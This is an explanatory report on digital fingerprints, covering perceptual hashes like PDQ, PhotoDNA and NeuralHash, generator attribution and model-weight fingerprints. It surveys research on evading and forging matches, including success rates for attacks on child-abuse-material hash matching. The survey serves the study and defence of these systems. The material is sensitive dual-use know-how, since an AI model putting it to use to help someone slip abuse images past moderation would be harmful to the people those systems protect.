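# Attributing AI-generated content and model weights with fingerprints under attack

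## What is a fingerprint, and how can it be attacked?

A digital fingerprint is a compact signature taken from a piece of content or an AI model. It can be stored and later compared with another item's signature to check whether the two share an origin. Online platforms have used fingerprints for well over a decade to find known illegal images and copyrighted video. More recently, researchers have used them to identify which image generator made a picture. They have also applied them to models themselves, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) are very expensive to produce but can be copied for very little.

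StopNCII.org is an example of the older use. An adult who fears that someone will post intimate pictures of them can compute a fingerprint of each picture on their own device, without uploading the picture. The fingerprints go into a shared bank, and participating platforms compare them with what their users upload. According to SWGfL, the British charity that developed the service with Meta, a matching image goes to moderation, and the platform decides under its own policy whether to take it down.

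An investigator with a fabricated photograph may have no earlier copy to compare it with, so they try to identify the image generator that produced it, possibly from the picture alone. Generators tend to leave faint, consistent patterns in their output that differ from one generator to another.

A developer may also suspect that a rival's model is a copy of its own. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes two real cases from 2024. In the first, Llama3-V turned out to be an uncredited derivative of another open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and public scrutiny of its answers eventually led to its withdrawal. In the second, an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It was a company's internal model, which had leaked after the company shared it privately for early access.

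### Why a fingerprint has to tolerate change

The usual tool for checking whether two files are identical is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, describes its defining property, the avalanche effect, in which even a slight alteration of the input produces a vastly different hash. Because changing even one bit breaks the match, a cryptographic hash is ideal for detecting tampering but nearly useless for recognizing a picture that someone has saved again at lower quality.

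A fingerprint must survive changes to the content or model it identifies. A perceptual hash, the kind that platforms apply to photographs, is meant to stay roughly the same when somebody compresses a picture or adjusts its brightness. StopNCII.org uses perceptual hashes for photographs but a cryptographic hash for video, so trimming a video is enough to lose the match. The service warns in its *FAQ* that cropping a photograph or adding a filter may also prevent recognition, in which case the edited picture needs its own hash. A model's fingerprint has to withstand other changes, such as fine-tuning (further training on new data), pruning (deleting some of the weights) and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision).

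All this requires a comparison that tolerates some differences. For hashes, the tolerance is set by the match threshold, the largest distance between two fingerprints that still counts as a match. Each stored fingerprint therefore matches the original, its innocent variants, and some items that the designer never had in mind. An attacker tries either to change a true copy just enough that it no longer matches or to make something unrelated match. A collision occurs when two different inputs have matching fingerprints, whether by chance or by design.

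The defender also can't simply reject suspicious edits because, as NIST points out, an attacker can alter a picture in ways that nobody can distinguish from ordinary distortion such as compression. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) add in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint.

### Evasion and forgery

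Evasion, which some papers call removal, means changing content or a model so that it no longer matches its true source. Forgery, or spoofing, means causing a false match, so that the content or model is attributed to the wrong source.

*Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) formally defines evasion and forgery for generated images. In its model of an attribution system, an extractor φ turns an image x into fingerprint features, and a classifier h maps those features to one generator from a fixed list, so the verdict is F(x) = h(φ(x)). The attacker alters x, whose true generator is y, to produce an image x′ within distance ε of x. Evasion succeeds if F(x′) ≠ y, while forgery requires F(x′) = yₜ, where yₜ is a specific wrong generator the attacker chose in advance.

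The budget exists because anyone can defeat a match by ruining the picture. Attacks on model fingerprints face a similar constraint, since a host who degrades a stolen model until nobody recognises it has little left to sell. Under these definitions, a system that must always pick a generator from its list will pick the wrong one after a successful evasion, usually with low confidence, even if the attacker wasn't trying to frame another generator.

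Evasion benefits people with something to hide, such as a user who reposts a blocked picture or a company that hosts a model without its owner's permission. It harms the person in the picture, or the developer who can no longer enforce a licence. Forgery benefits other attackers. The University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds*, a news release about Yao and Juarez's work, gives the example of an attacker who pins harmful images on a legitimate company whose systems never made them. Young and colleagues describe attackers who make a genuine recording appear synthetic, or a synthetic one genuine, to damage a reputation or spread disinformation. A forged match with a list of banned images can put an innocent uploader under suspicion.

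Young and colleagues also list denial of service, in which the attacker overloads the checking service so that nobody gets an answer. An attacker might do this just before a disinformation campaign that needs only a few hours to work.

### Errors, accidental and deliberate

A false positive is a match declared between unrelated items, and a false negative is a true match that the system misses. Both can happen without an attacker, but evasion deliberately causes false negatives and forgery deliberately causes false positives. Error rates measured on ordinary files are therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform against an adversary. Earlier studies had reported attribution accuracy above 90 per cent on untouched images, but Yao and Juarez found that removal attacks often succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when the attacker could inspect the system, and more than half the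 time when the attacker could not.

These attack success rates are not directly comparable because each study defines success differently. Yao and Juarez attacked only images that the system had already attributed correctly, so their rate is the share of those images on which the attack succeeded. Nasery and colleagues, who studied language models, measured the fraction of an owner's test queries that failed to produce the expected answer.

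The two errors are seldom equally harmful. NIST notes that a false positive can be extremely damaging in many settings, and mentions students wrongly accused of cheating because of software that claims to detect AI-written text. Some researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate (the share of unrelated items wrongly declared a match) at a very low value, such as 0.01 per cent, and report how many true matches the system finds.

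### Who can see what

White-box access lets an attacker inspect a system's internals, while black-box access lets them at most send inputs and see outputs. Yao and Juarez divide attackers along these lines. Their white-box attacker has the extractor and the classifier, perhaps because the defender published the system or an insider leaked it. A weaker attacker has neither, but knows the candidate generators and can collect images from each. The weakest knows nothing about the system and can only try ordinary edits such as compression or blurring. In their scheme, this attacker cannot forge a fingerprint because they have no access to the generator whose fingerprint they would need to imitate.

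None of these attackers has access to a generator's internals. The University of Edinburgh release describes the strongest one as having full knowledge of the image generator, but in the study that knowledge is of the fingerprinting system. The distinction matters for defence. In their later proposal, *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) separate access to the generator from access to the detector and make the detector depend on a secret key. An attacker who knows the whole published method may then still lack the detector used to check the image.

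Nasery and colleagues assume that the adversary holds the stolen weights of a fingerprinted model and can study or alter them at leisure, while the owner can only query the suspect service and read the replies. The adversary also knows how the fingerprinting method works, but not the random choices the owner made when applying it. Owners sometimes have more access. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) allows for white-box verification, where the suspect model is available as a checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights) because somebody republished it openly or a forensic examiner obtained it lawfully.

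"Black-box" in the name of a fingerprinting method generally describes what the verifier can access. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) uses the word in that sense, because its method uses only the image, without the prompt or random seed that produced it.

### Four kinds of signature

Authors use the word "fingerprint" loosely. Young and colleagues use it to mean a hash, Yao and Juarez use it for the traces a generator leaves by accident, and others use it for marks added deliberately. We need to distinguish four kinds of signature.

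A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image, audio or video file that changes little when someone edits the file lightly. The code is stored in a database, sometimes with a thumbnail for a person to check the result. Anyone with both the hash function and the database can check a file for a match. In practice, that means platforms and the organisations that maintain the databases. A match indicates that the upload closely resembles a listed file. Because different files can share a hash, Young and colleagues recommend manual review, and they consider these fingerprints useful for forensic work but unfit for high-confidence verification. The database also poses a privacy risk. NIST warns that an AI model can reconstruct the picture from some kinds of hash, so the database needs protection even when it contains no pictures.

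A passive fingerprint is a trace that a generator unintentionally leaves in its outputs. Cameras provide a precedent, since manufacturing imperfections in an image sensor leave a stable mark on every photograph it takes (*Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images*, 2025). In one approach, the analyst runs each generated picture Xᵢ through a denoising filter f and keeps the residual, Rᵢ = Xᵢ − f(Xᵢ). The analyst estimates a pattern for the generator from these residuals, stores it, and measures how strongly the residual of a picture of unknown origin correlates with it. Other methods store a trained classifier instead. Anyone who can obtain enough of a generator's pictures can estimate the pattern or train the classifier without the provider's cooperation.

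What a match means depends on the task. Closed-world attribution assumes that one of a known set of generators made the picture, and the system returns the best fit. In open-world verification, the system receives a picture with a claimed source and accepts or rejects the claim, so its errors are false acceptances and false rejections. For the open-world case, Yao and Juarez envisage an auditor who checks whether a provider still serves the model version it had certified or has swapped in a cheaper near-copy.

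A watermark is a signal that someone deliberately embeds in content and that a matching detector can read. The provider, or whoever else controls the content before release, has to cooperate. The verifier needs a detector and often a secret key, but not a stored copy of each picture. The simplest watermarks can only be detected as present or absent, while others carry an identifier that links to a fuller record. Designers also choose who can read a watermark. Young and colleagues distinguish three types: private watermarks, which only a small internal group can read; restricted ones, which are licensed to trusted parties such as journalists; and public ones, which anybody can check. A match shows that the signal is present, but an attacker may have forged it, so a match doesn't prove that the provider put it there.

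A model fingerprint is intrinsic if the model already has it, and embedded if the owner trains or edits it in. To check a model through a hosted service, the owner typically keeps a secret list of queries and the response each should draw from the model. In the usual test, described in *IrisFP* (2026), the owner or an authorised verifier sends the queries to the suspect model, counts the expected responses, and deems the model infringing if the count passes a threshold. In *Collapsed Generation*, the owner also commits the fingerprints to a trusted third party before releasing the model, which makes it harder to invent them afterwards.

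A match of this kind is a claim that the suspect is a derived model, meaning that someone made its weights by altering the owner's. Usage of the term varies. *IrisFP* counts distillation (training a new model on another model's outputs) among the modifications a fingerprint should survive, although a distilled model contains none of the original weights.

Nasery and colleagues list five properties that designers want in a fingerprint. It should not harm the model's performance, and it should be verifiable when present and absent from other people's models. It should also survive changes to the weights and to how the model is run, and its queries should be hard to spot. They found that designers had mostly tested whether fingerprints survive ordinary use, such as light fine-tuning, and had rarely considered a host who was trying to evade detection.

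### Three claims a match might support

People infer more from a match than it establishes. The most modest claim is that one file is a copy of another, which is what a perceptual hash is built to detect and what a person can often check by looking at the two images. Such a match doesn't establish what the file shows or whether anybody may share it. NIST observes that listing an image in a database of abusive images asserts that it is abusive but gives no further context, and that consent is typically not visible in a picture. The platforms working with StopNCII.org therefore review matching images under their own policies.

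Showing that a picture came from a particular model requires a passive fingerprint or a watermark, while showing that one model came from another requires a model fingerprint. Either claim is weaker than it sounds when the system could only choose from a fixed list, because the true source may not be on it. An accurate claim can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who makes one trivial change to a genuine photograph with an AI tool, which truthfully marks the file as AI-modified. A crude checker then reads the mark and displays the photograph as AI-generated, so a real event looks invented even though nobody forged a signal.

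"This person is responsible" does not follow from either of the other claims. Many people may use the same generator, and the person who uploads a picture may not have made it. Some schemes are designed to narrow this gap. *WOUAF* (2023), for example, alters an image model's weights so that pictures can be attributed to an individual user. But the mark identifies only a particular copy of the model. Showing who was operating it and what they meant to do takes evidence from outside the file, such as account records or testimony.

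## How does a perceptual hash decide that two images match?

A perceptual hash discards nearly everything in a picture except its broad layout of light and dark, so two copies of the picture end up with almost the same short code. PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) open-sourced in 2019, is a good example because anyone can inspect it. Facebook wrote PDQ from scratch but credits pHash, an older open-source hash, as the inspiration (*Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, 2019).

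### From pixels to 256 bits

PDQ starts by removing detail from the picture. According to pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), which documents an independent version of the algorithm, the software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and converts it to greyscale. It then blurs the picture and reduces it to a 64 by 64 grid of brightness values. These steps remove colour, fine texture and most of the noise that compression adds.

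The next step, a discrete cosine transform, describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from slow gradations across the whole picture to fine ripples. If g(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is, apart from a constant factor,

c(u, v) = Σ g(x, y) · cos[π(2x + 1)u/128] · cos[π(2y + 1)v/128],

where the sum runs over all 64 × 64 grid points. PDQ keeps a 16-by-16 block of low frequencies, with u and v each running from 1 to 16, and drops the rest.

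PDQ then turns the 256 strengths into bits, writing a 1 for each strength above their median and a 0 for the rest. With just four strengths, 9, −2, 4 and −7, the median is 1 and the code is 1010. If compression changes them to 8, −1, 5 and −7, the median moves to 2 but the code stays the same. pHash also compares each value with the median but produces only 64 bits, according to *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021).

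Brightening a picture or raising its contrast flips no bits unless the edit pushes pixels to pure black or pure white. Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel, which leaves every c(u, v) unchanged because each wave's peaks and troughs cancel out over the grid. Raising the contrast multiplies all the strengths and their median by the same number, so each strength stays on the same side of the median.

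To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. Meta's documentation, as quoted by pkg.go.dev, recommends treating a distance of 31 or less as a match. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test for the Australian Federal Police, gives the recommended limit as 30. The two limits are equivalent because the distance is always even. Splitting at the median gives each hash 128 ones and 128 zeros, so for every position where the first hash has a 1 and the second has a 0, there must be another where the reverse is true.

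The rule is unreliable for pictures with little detail. In a photograph of a blank wall, all the strengths are close to zero, and noise determines which side of the median each one falls on. PDQ therefore gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, and Meta recommends discarding the hashes of pictures that score 49 or less.

### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Many platforms use the PhotoDNA hash to find known child sexual abuse material. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid and has never published the full algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructs the likely steps from public information. The software shrinks a greyscale version of the image to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. In each square it measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically,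 which gives four numbers per square and 144 in all. Each number runs from 0 to 255, so the hash is 1,152 bits long.

PhotoDNA's hash values are graded numbers rather than bits, so users usually compare two hashes x and y by Euclidean distance, √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)². In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs exactly matched PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. They found that the hash depends only on the sum of the red, green and blue values at each pixel, so swapping two colours with the same sum doesn't change it.

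Apple's NeuralHash, announced in 2021 to check photos being uploaded to iCloud, replaces the hand-written measurements with a neural network. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac and described it in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021). The network turns a 360 by 360 pixel colour picture into a list z of 128 numbers. Apple trained it by contrastive learning, which rewards it for giving similar lists to altered versions of one picture and dissimilar lists to different pictures. A fixed matrix B then turns the 128 numbers into 96, as y = Bz. Each bit of the hash is 1 or 0 depending on the sign of one entry of y, so it records which side of a plane z falls on.

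Apple withdrew the scanning plan after criticism over privacy, but NeuralHash is still on its devices. NeuralHash can in principle learn to ignore any edit that its designers include in training, whereas PDQ and PhotoDNA tolerate only the edits that their arithmetic happens to cancel out. But nobody can tell from the network's 1.8 million parameters which pictures it will confuse, so researchers have to test it to find its errors.

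### What coin tosses predict

A threshold of 31 lets about 12 per cent of PDQ's bits differ. To see how often two unrelated pictures would come that close by luck, suppose that every bit is an independent fair coin toss. The distance D then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 8, and

P(D ≤ 31) = Σₖ C(256, k) / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³⁸, for k from 0 to 31.

A platform that compared a billion uploads with a million hashes would make 10¹⁵ comparisons. At those odds, it could expect about 10⁻²² accidental matches, or effectively none. The probability is slightly smaller if we account for each hash having equal numbers of ones and zeros.

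Real pictures come close to this model on average, but some pairs are much more alike than it predicts. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) compared each of about a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. PDQ distances had a mean of exactly half the bits and a standard deviation of 8.2 bits, almost what coin tosses would give. Among 50 million coin-toss comparisons, the closest pair should differ in about 84 bits, but the closest real pair differed in 10. For pHash the closest pair differed in 6 of 64 bits, and for NeuralHash in 5 of 96.

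Some of those close pairs may be related. McKeown and Buchanan had removed only files that were identical byte for byte, so the collection could still have held two shots of one scene or two saved versions of one photograph. Such pairs can still cause false matches on a platform, because people take and post near-identical pictures. A match between two separate photographs of the same landmark is false if only one is on the list.

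A shared layout can also make the hashes of different pictures more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around unrelated photographs, the mean distance between their pHashes fell from 49 to 43 per cent of the bits, while NeuralHash distances barely changed. In police data, Dalins and colleagues found that certain PDQ bits were biased towards 1 or 0 within a single kind of material, and that the bias faded when they pooled several collections. They suggest that each genre has its own recurring compositions, such as a head and shoulders against a plain background in passport photographs.

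### Faces that collide by accident

Faces are the extreme case of accidental matches. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 celebrity photographs, none altered to force a match, and looked for different-looking pictures with exactly the same NeuralHash. NeuralHash needed about 70,000 pictures to produce its first such collision, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash should need about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion. The full set produced 12 collisions, and 270 after the researchers heavily blurred the photographs. A comparison set of pictures without people produced none.

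The gap arises because the bits differ from coin tosses in two ways. First, many are lopsided for faces, with 30 of the 96 equal to 1 less than 35 or more than 65 per cent of the time. A bit that is 1 with probability p agrees between two random pictures with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a bit that is 1 in 80 per cent of faces agrees 68 per cent of the time instead of 50. Lopsidedness alone would still have put the first collision at about 12 trillion pictures. Second, the bits are correlated, so agreement on one makes agreement on another more likely, and this accounts for most of the gap.

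Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel summarise the loss as an effective length, the length of an ideal hash that would collide as often. For NeuralHash on faces it is about 31 bits. PhotoDNA's hash is twelve times as long as NeuralHash's, but its effective length is only about 34 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29 at 175. Microsoft hasn't disclosed the threshold it uses, and the 150 and 175 used here come from earlier research. That research reported no false matches below a distance of 200, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one at 144 and found 32 below 175.

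The images were mostly frontal portraits of celebrities, which resemble each other more than ordinary uploads, so the figures probably overstate the problem for a mixed stream of pictures. The researchers requested a test on abuse material from organisations that hold it, but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper. Apple reproduced all their NeuralHash results.

### Why a tiny error rate can still swamp the true matches

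Suppose a system wrongly matches only one unrelated upload in a million, counting the comparison with the whole list as a single test. A platform that receives a billion uploads will see about 1,000 false matches. If the uploads also contain 100 true copies and the system finds them all, the share of alerts that are right is

100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9 per cent,

or one in eleven. The error rate hasn't changed, but true copies are so rare that even a tiny fraction of everything else outnumbers them. If the system missed a quarter of the copies, about one alert in fourteen would be right.

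Each entry added to the list also raises the chance of a false match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a set of a million face pictures, 0.005 per cent would accidentally match another at PhotoDNA's stricter threshold of 150. An uploaded face picture compared with a list of a million others would have about the same chance of a false match. A billion such uploads would produce about 50,000 false matches, and if 100 of the uploads were true copies, only about one alert in 500 would be correct. At a threshold of 175, the estimated rate is 0.16 per cent, about thirty times higher.

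The European Commission, by contrast, has put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. If that were the rate per upload, a billion uploads would most likely produce no false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Farid that doesn't explain how he arrived at it. Their own estimate is more than two million times higher. They extrapolated it from a single false match at that threshold, so it could easily be several times too high or too low, but it wouldn't be off by a factor of millions for pictures of this kind.

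Platforms can add safeguards against false matches. Apple planned to act on an account only after a minimum number of matches, which its engineers put at around 30, and to have a person check the pictures before making a report. It estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Requiring 30 matches makes wrongful flags much less likely if false matches fall on users at random, but it gives less protection to someone who keeps 30 near-identical shots of a scene that resembles a listed picture.

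### Which edits break which hash

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more altered copies, so the choice depends on how much ordinary editing changes a hash. McKeown and Buchanan edited 250,000 photographs and measured the distance between each edited copy's hash and the original's. The table shows the average share of bits that changed. For comparison, PDQ's recommended threshold allows 12 per cent.

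| Edit | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression to 30 per cent quality | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Enlargement to 150 per cent | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Reduction to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 2.5% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Small watermark in one corner | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Cropping 5 per cent from each side | 16.9% | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Adding a 30-pixel black border | 26.6% | 39.5% | 7.6% |
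| Mirroring | 49.0% | 49.8% | 28.2% |

Compression and resizing are harmless because these hashes all start by shrinking the picture. Cropping and borders disrupt pHash and PDQ because the remaining content stretches or shrinks to fill the same grid, so the waves line up with different parts of the scene. NeuralHash handles these changes much better, which would be consistent with training on cropped pictures, though Apple hasn't published its training details.

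Mirroring defeats PDQ because reversing the columns changes the sign of every c(u, v) with an odd u, which is half of the 256 values. Since the median lies close to zero, about half the bits flip, and the mirror image's hash is as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be. PDQ can compensate by producing eight hashes for each picture, one for every combination of mirroring and quarter turns, but this requires more comparisons and creates more chances of a false match.

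The Australian test found the same strengths and weaknesses on real case material, 225,887 images from ten police investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96 per cent of the images stayed within a PDQ distance of 30, and almost 95 per cent kept exactly the same hash. Thumbnails 256 pixels long nearly always matched, but those of 32 pixels were unreliable. A large opaque logo, a quarter as wide as the picture's shorter side, made the system miss just over half the copies, so the table's finding that watermarks have little effect holds only for small ones. Cropping away less than 5 per cent of a picture lost the match, as did rotating it by more than about five degrees. The closest of the eight hashes to a cropped picture was still about 57 bits away on average. Catching those copies would require nearly doubling the threshold, which Dalins and colleagues warn would bring in more false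 matches.

NeuralHash is also sensitive to rotation. Struppek and colleagues applied ordinary edits to 1.28 million images and found that rotating an image by one degree changed more than 5 per cent of the hash's bits, while rotating it by 32 degrees changed more than 30 per cent. Doubling the contrast changed about 37 per cent. Shifting the hue changed 10 to 15 per cent, because NeuralHash works in colour, but adjusting the saturation changed only 1 or 2 per cent.

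*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) compares PhotoDNA, PDQ and a newer version of NeuralHash on 1,000 images. It measures how often an edit changed at least 30 per cent of a hash's bits, a far looser limit than PDQ's own. Compression and resizing never changed that many. Rotation by a random angle changed that many in every PhotoDNA and PDQ hash and in 96 per cent of NeuralHashes. A vignette filter, which darkens the corners, did so in 94 per cent of PhotoDNA hashes, 57 per cent of NeuralHashes and 44 per cent of PDQ hashes.

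PhotoDNA performed poorly partly because its hashes were compared bit by bit. Each hash consists of numbers from 0 to 255, and a change from 127 to 128 is tiny in Euclidean distance but alters all eight binary digits. Steinebach used Euclidean distance on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses and found PhotoDNA very robust to JPEG compression and resizing. At a threshold of 100, it recognised about 90 per cent of the compressed copies.

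PhotoDNA handled cropping less well. Steinebach scaled the photographs to 400 pixels on the longer side, and matching a copy with a single row and column of pixels removed required a threshold between 125 and 150. Removing nine of each, which few people would notice, required one between 225 and 250. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found their first false match between faces at 144, and stopped their analysis at 225 because false matches multiplied above that. For portraits, then, no single PhotoDNA threshold can catch slightly cropped copies without also matching pictures of different people.

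## How well do perceptual hashes withstand attack?

An attacker who can run a perceptual hash on their own computer can nearly always alter a picture to avoid a match, and can often create a false match. This mattered less while platforms ran their hashes on their own servers, where outsiders could not experiment with them. The weakness became a public issue in August 2021, when Apple announced that it would run NeuralHash on its customers' devices.

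### The NeuralHash episode

Apple planned to hash each photo on the device before it was uploaded to iCloud, and to compare the hash with an encrypted list based on material held by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and other child-protection agencies. The device would send each photo with a sealed voucher containing the result of the comparison and an encrypted copy of the photo. Apple could open an account's matching vouchers only once their number passed a set limit.

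This design put the neural network on every device, and outsiders soon extracted it. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) recount in *Squint Hard Enough* that anonymous researchers quickly showed how to alter a picture so that its NeuralHash matched another picture's. Apple called access to the network "expected behavior" and pointed to its other safeguards: the minimum number of matches, the human review, and a second, undisclosed hash that its servers would use to check matching pictures.

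Apple's second hash and human review were a reasonable defense against forged matches, since a picture built to fool NeuralHash would also have to fool a hash the attacker had never seen, and then a human reviewer. But they did not prevent evasion, because a picture altered to avoid a NeuralHash match would never reach them. They also did not satisfy critics who objected to any scanning on private devices. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022.

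End-to-end encryption hides messages from the service that carries them, so governments and researchers have proposed client-side scanning, in which the phone checks each picture before encrypting it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would require messaging services to be able to detect abuse material. Most research on attacking perceptual hashes focuses on client-side scanning.

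### Escaping a match

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye assumed black-box access with unlimited queries, which is roughly what client-side scanning gives every user. They attacked five hashes, including PDQ and pHash, in ten runs of 1,000 images each, and tried three match thresholds for every hash. The attack failed on only one image, in one run against a simple hash called aHash, so its success rate was above 99.9 per cent.

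Some of the altered pictures were visibly changed, however. The researchers measured the damage as the typical change (the root mean square) to a picture's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted anything up to 0.10 as imperceptible, which is generous, since it equals about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. At the loosest thresholds, 95.3 per cent of attacks on a hash called dHash stayed within that limit, as did 86.8 per cent for aHash, 83.5 per cent for pHash and 73.4 per cent for PDQ. PDQ's loosest threshold was 90 bits, almost three times what Meta recommends, so escaping a system that uses Meta's setting would take less damage.

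Jain and colleagues also considered how a platform could respond. It could loosen the threshold further, but it would then wrongly flag more of ordinary users' images. With a list of 100,000 pictures and the 4.5 billion images shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017, they estimated that PDQ would wrongly flag about a million images a day at a threshold of 70 and about 1.6 billion at 90. The platform could instead add the hashes of altered copies to its list. But when the researchers attacked 100 images 50 times each, the resulting hashes were about as far from one another as the threshold distance, so listing one altered copy would seldom catch another.

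Requiring a minimum number of matches, as in Apple's design, doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers modelled users who each share 1,000 images. Each offender's images included 100 from the list, all altered to escape detection, while other users' images included none from the list. Offenders and other users were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because an altered image was flagged about as rarely as an unrelated one.

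Struppek and colleagues attacked NeuralHash with white-box access, using 10,000 images and three methods that differed in how much of the picture the attacker could change. The attacks succeeded between 98.2 and 100 per cent of the time. A single flipped bit counted as success, which would defeat a system that requires identical hashes but not one that tolerates a few differences. They therefore repeated the least restricted attack, requiring more bits to change. It still succeeded every time, even when more than half the bits had to change. The altered pictures stayed close to the originals, with an average structural similarity of 0.96 (identical pictures score 1).

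There is less evidence on evading PhotoDNA, which Microsoft shares only under confidentiality agreements. Prokos and colleagues attacked a program that had leaked in 2021 and behaved like PhotoDNA. Their attacker could see only whether two pictures matched, not the hash. They published an example of an altered boat photograph that looked the same but escaped a match, but they gave no success rate. The secrecy has offered less protection since Deryck and colleagues published their description of the function.

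### Forcing a match

Forgery is harder than evasion because the attacker has to reach a particular hash, whereas an evader can change the hash in any way. Even so, Struppek and colleagues gave 90.8 per cent of their 10,000 images the same 96-bit NeuralHash as a picture on a stand-in list made from 20,580 photographs of dogs. Each image only had to match the entry whose hash was already nearest, so a forger who needs one specific entry would have a harder task. Many of the altered images had discoloured patches, which were sometimes conspicuous.

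Prokos and colleagues tested whether an attacker could match the PhotoDNA or PDQ hash of a specific target image, using 30 randomly chosen pairs of images. The attacker knew the target's hash but didn't need the target image, and could hash candidate images freely. To set the threshold for a match, the researchers compared 157 different photographs with each other and chose a value just below the distance between the two closest hashes. The threshold was 90 bits for PDQ and, for PhotoDNA, a total difference of 1,800 across the 144 numbers in the hash. The attack reached the PDQ threshold for all 30 pairs. It reached the PhotoDNA threshold for 17 pairs in the main run and for 25 to 27 in a comparison of several variants.

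PDQ was still harder to attack than PhotoDNA, because its forgeries were much noisier. The attack could give PDQ pairs identical hashes, but only with heavy visible damage, whereas a PhotoDNA forgery with a distance of 342 looked only slightly degraded. The PDQ result also depends on the loose threshold of 90. A forgery that just meets it would fail on a platform that uses Meta's threshold of 31.

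Attacks were much more successful with access to the hash function itself. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate each hash and attacked the imitation, but none of the resulting forgeries worked on the original. This supports keeping the function on a server, although the test covered only one kind of imitation.

Finding a collision is even easier for an attacker who doesn't care which two pictures collide. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel began to see accidental PhotoDNA matches between unaltered celebrity portraits after about 25,000 to 130,000 hash evaluations, depending on the threshold.

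Someone who can forge a match could send a victim a harmless-looking picture that the victim's phone would then report. They could also tamper with the list. Prokos and colleagues describe an attacker who alters an illegal picture until its hash matches that of, say, a political campaign image, and then gets the illegal picture listed, so that everyone who shares the campaign image is flagged. Struppek and colleagues add that a government could spread pictures altered to trigger a match among its critics and learn who has saved them.

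On an ordinary platform, a human reviewer would see that the flagged picture is harmless, and the platform could already read the user's files. Under client-side scanning, a match exposes a picture that the company could not otherwise see. By the time a reviewer dismisses the alarm, someone has already read a private message, and an attacker inside the company may have needed only the sender's identity.

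### Why a later study called the same hashes robust

Madden and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and a newer version of NeuralHash on 100 images, with black-box access. They counted an evasion only if it changed at least 30 per cent of the hash's bits and kept the typical change per colour value in the image below 0.10. The best attack evaded PDQ on 1 per cent of images and NeuralHash on 28 per cent. No forgery succeeded against any of the three.

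Most of the disagreement comes from how many queries the attacker could make. Madden and colleagues count up to eight million queries per image in Jain and colleagues' earlier attack on PDQ, while their own attack stopped at about 5,000. Both studies allowed the same visible damage and required similar changes to the hash (35 per cent of the bits at Jain and colleagues' loosest threshold), but the earlier attack succeeded 73 per cent of the time and the later one 1 per cent.

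The definition of a successful forgery also differed. Madden and colleagues required the forged hash to differ from the target in no more than 10 per cent of its bits, whereas Prokos and colleagues allowed up to 35 per cent for PDQ. The earlier forgeries also took 600,000 queries or more, and their typical change per colour value was 0.19 for PhotoDNA and 0.42 for PDQ, well over the limit of 0.10.

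The smaller number of queries is realistic for a hash that runs on a company's server, where each query is an upload that the company can count and block, but not for a hash on the attacker's own phone, where only time limits the number of queries. Madden and colleagues also say that slow software limited how many queries they could run, so the figure of 5,000 partly reflects the speed of their software. Requiring 30 per cent of the bits to change also makes PDQ look safer than it is at Meta's setting, where an evader needs to change only 32 bits, or 12.5 per cent.

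Even under these limits, 92 per cent of evasion attempts against PhotoDNA succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that all three hashes are robust. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers again compared PhotoDNA hashes bit by bit.

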